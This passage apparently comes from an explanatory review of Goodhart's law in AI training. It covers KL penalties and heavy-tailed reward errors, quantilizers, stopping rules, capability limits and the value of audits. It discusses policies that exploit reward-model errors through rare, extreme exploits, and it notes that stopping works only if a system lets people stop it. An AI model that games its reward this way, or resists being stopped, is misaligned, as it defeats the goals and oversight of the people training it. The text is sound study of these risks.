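Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result for independent, light-tailed errors when true value has no upper limit. As β approaches zero, expected true value grows without limit. Independence matters because e^(P/β) equals e^(U/β) × e^(ε/β), so the policy favors high true values separately from high errors. (The proof needs a best policy to exist for every β, which fails for exponential errors. If the error is exponential with a mean of 1 and β is 1 or less, the penalized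 reward has no maximum.)

With heavy-tailed errors, some policies provably get an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small divergence. One way to build such a policy is to raise the total probability of responses with errors above a high level t to 10/t. Since those errors are at least t, they add at least 10 to the average reward. The divergence is roughly (10/t) × log(10/(t·S(t))), where S(t) is the original probability of such errors.

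| Level t | Divergence if S(t) = t⁻³ | Divergence if S(t) = e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

As t grows, the KL divergence from the base model goes to zero with the power law but never falls much below 10 with the exponential tail. With the power law, replacing 10 with a larger number therefore gives any reward desired. In the last row, 99,999 responses in 100,000 are what the base model would have produced, so if true value is light-tailed, its average hardly changes. The power-law half of the result does not require the error to be independent of true value.

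A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could not make the same change. At t = 1,000 in the power-law case, the change makes the extreme responses 10 million times as likely, while the quantilizer can make them at most 100 times as likely. A small limit on the chi-squared divergence (χ²), the measure Laidlaw and colleagues use, would also prevent the change, because its χ² is about 100,000. In general, the average proxy value can't rise by more than √χ² times the proxy's standard deviation before the change, so a small χ² rules out a large gain whenever that standard deviation is finite.

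The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow when β is fixed, which may allow true value to grow too. They worry more about the common practice of holding divergence at a fixed target. Once the reward is large, a model under this constraint gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses. Capping the reward prevents this problem but can distort the goal. For example, capped rewards give a stock-trading program no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

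To see which case applies in practice, they tested two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the units of text that language models process) with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would overrate. If 1 per cent of responses were the best text they found, the divergence would be 13.35 and the average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The same divergence would be enough to keep only the top 1.6 in a million ordinary responses.

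These measurements are limited evidence against the heavy-tailed problem in those two models. They are measurements of rewards, and light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors. The search also covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Even light-tailed errors guarantee a good outcome only if they are independent of true value. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under strong optimization, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because the errors depended on true value. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

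### Stopping when true value falls

Neth proposes optimizing the best available proxy until true value starts to fall, then stopping, looking for a better proxy and repeating. The decision-maker needs to know only whether true value is rising or falling, not by how much. In his example, where utility is x + y and the proxy is x, an optimizer that starts at (2, 2) would stop when utility reaches 6 instead of continuing until it falls to 4.25.

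Stopping optimization doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since true value may fall from the first step. It's also possible only if the system lets people stop it. The main difficulty is knowing when to stop, because people use a proxy when true value is hard to observe. Neth adds that the harm may appear only after a delay, and that true value may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, while optimization is still helping.

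Even a direct signal, such as an audit, is noisy. Suppose the decision-maker audits 25 systems at each stage, and their true values vary with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the true average rises by 1 point per stage, the audited average will still fall from one stage to the next 31 per cent of the time. Reducing these false alarms to 5 per cent takes about 270 audits per stage.

Waiting for a clear fall before stopping also loses some of the gain, though only a little at first. With the constants used earlier, the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling peaks at a gain of 1.25 when d = 2.5. The gain is still 1.05 at d = 3.5, but only 0.45 at d = 4.5. A decision-maker who expects a delayed signal should therefore increase selection in small steps and wait for the results of each one.

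Changing the proxy can work better than stopping if more information is available. Neth discusses a scheme from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that repeatedly moves resources from the feature where a unit adds the least true value to the one where it adds the most. Under their compactness condition, this reaches the best state. But it requires measuring every feature and its effect on true value, and Neth points out that anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

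### Limiting the optimizer's capability

A weaker optimizer finds fewer ways to exploit a bad objective. Marklund and colleagues argue that a highly capable agent needs an enormous amount of information about human preferences to avoid catastrophe, but they also prove that a limited agent can benefit from very little. For any positive number of bits, there is a proxy containing no more information than that, and a limit on the agent, that together give a better expected result than acting without information.

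Their limited agent maximizes λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL, where λ measures optimization pressure. The KL term measures how far the agent diverges from a random choice among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. Suppose there are two such policies, one really worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing at random gives 0.5 on average. Using a proxy that picks the better one 55 per cent of the time gives 0.51, and neither choice is dangerous.

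The theorem requires only that such policies sometimes differ in true value. It doesn't provide a way to find the right proxy or λ, or to predict how large the gain will be. A policy outside the starting set has an infinite divergence, so the agent never uses it. A small starting set keeps the agent safe largely by limiting its options, but if the set includes every policy, safety depends on choosing λ well.

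Mathematically, this is a divergence penalty with a particular starting point. Marklund and colleagues assume that true rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, so the heavy-tailed problem doesn't arise. They count early stopping as another way to limit capability, since it restricts how much the agent learns about its environment. They suggest updating the objective as the agent works, for instance by having it ask about outcomes it is unsure of, because all such limits also reduce the good that a capable agent could do.

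### What a better measurement is worth

Asking or auditing has value only if the answer could change the decision. In the comparison of noisy and precise readings, the candidate with the precise reading has an expected value of 70 and a remaining standard deviation of 4.47, while the candidate with the noisy reading has 65 and 7.07. Without an audit, the decision-maker picks the candidate with the precise reading and expects 70. Suppose that perfect audits would reveal both true values before the choice, and that the remaining uncertainties are independent and normal.

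1. The noisy candidate's value minus the precise one's has a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of √(20 + 50) = 8.37.
2. The audits change the choice only if this difference is positive, which happens 27 per cent of the time. The gain is then the size of the difference.
3. With z = 5/8.37 = 0.598, the average gain is 8.37 × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))] = 8.37 × (0.334 − 0.598 × 0.275), or about 1.4 points.

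Auditing both candidates is therefore worth 1.4 points, auditing only the noisy one is worth 1.0, and auditing only the precise one is worth 0.3. If each audit uses resources worth 0.5 points, it is best to audit only the noisy candidate, for a net gain of 0.5 points, compared with 0.4 for auditing both.

The value of auditing the noisy candidate falls from 1.0 to 0.42 if the audit has an independent error with a standard deviation of 7.07. The value also falls quickly as the gap between the candidates' expected values grows. If the noisy candidate had an expected value of 50 instead of 65, perfect audits of both candidates would be worth only about 0.02 points.

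Audits that reveal the shape of μ can be worth much more because the decision-maker can reuse the result. In the running example, the best of a million systems is worth about 84.4 if the straight line continues beyond the audited scores and about 72.9 if it levels off. Suppose these two cases are equally likely and the alternative is a system known to be worth 80. The average of the two cases is 78.7, so without an audit the decision-maker keeps the alternative. Learning which case is true gains 4.4 points half the time, or 2.2 points per decision on average. Over 100 similar decisions, audits of extreme scores would therefore be worth up to 220 points.

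The same reasoning applies to the utility given up to learn the true value. Neth compares it with the ideal proxy loss, which is the best possible utility minus the utility from maximizing the proxy. In his example, the best possible utility is 6.64 and the ideal proxy loss is 2.39.

That comparison can overstate the value of the knowledge, because the decision-maker may have a better option than maximizing the proxy. They can leave things as they are or, if they have a reliable signal, raise x only until utility starts to fall.

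| Starting point | Leave as is | Maximize x | Raise x until utility falls | Most to pay for true utility, without a stopping signal | Most to pay for true utility, with a stopping signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 6 | 2.39 | 0.64 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 6.58 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

From (3, 3), giving up 2 units of utility to find and maximize true utility would leave 4.64, which is better than maximizing the proxy but worse than doing nothing. The stopping signal is worth up to 1.75 from (2, 2), where the best option without it is to maximize x, and up to 0.58 from (3, 3), where the best option without it is to do nothing.
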